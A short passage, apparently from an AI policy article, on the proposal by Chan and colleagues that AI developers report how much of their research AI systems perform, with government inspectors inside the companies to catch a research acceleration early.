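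Asking the companies directly could shorten the delay considerably. Chan and colleagues propose that AI developers report what share of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Some companies voluntarily publish parts of this, but coverage is uneven. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at power plants. An inspector could notice a research acceleration in its first weeks, before BEA had published GDP for even one full quarter of it.
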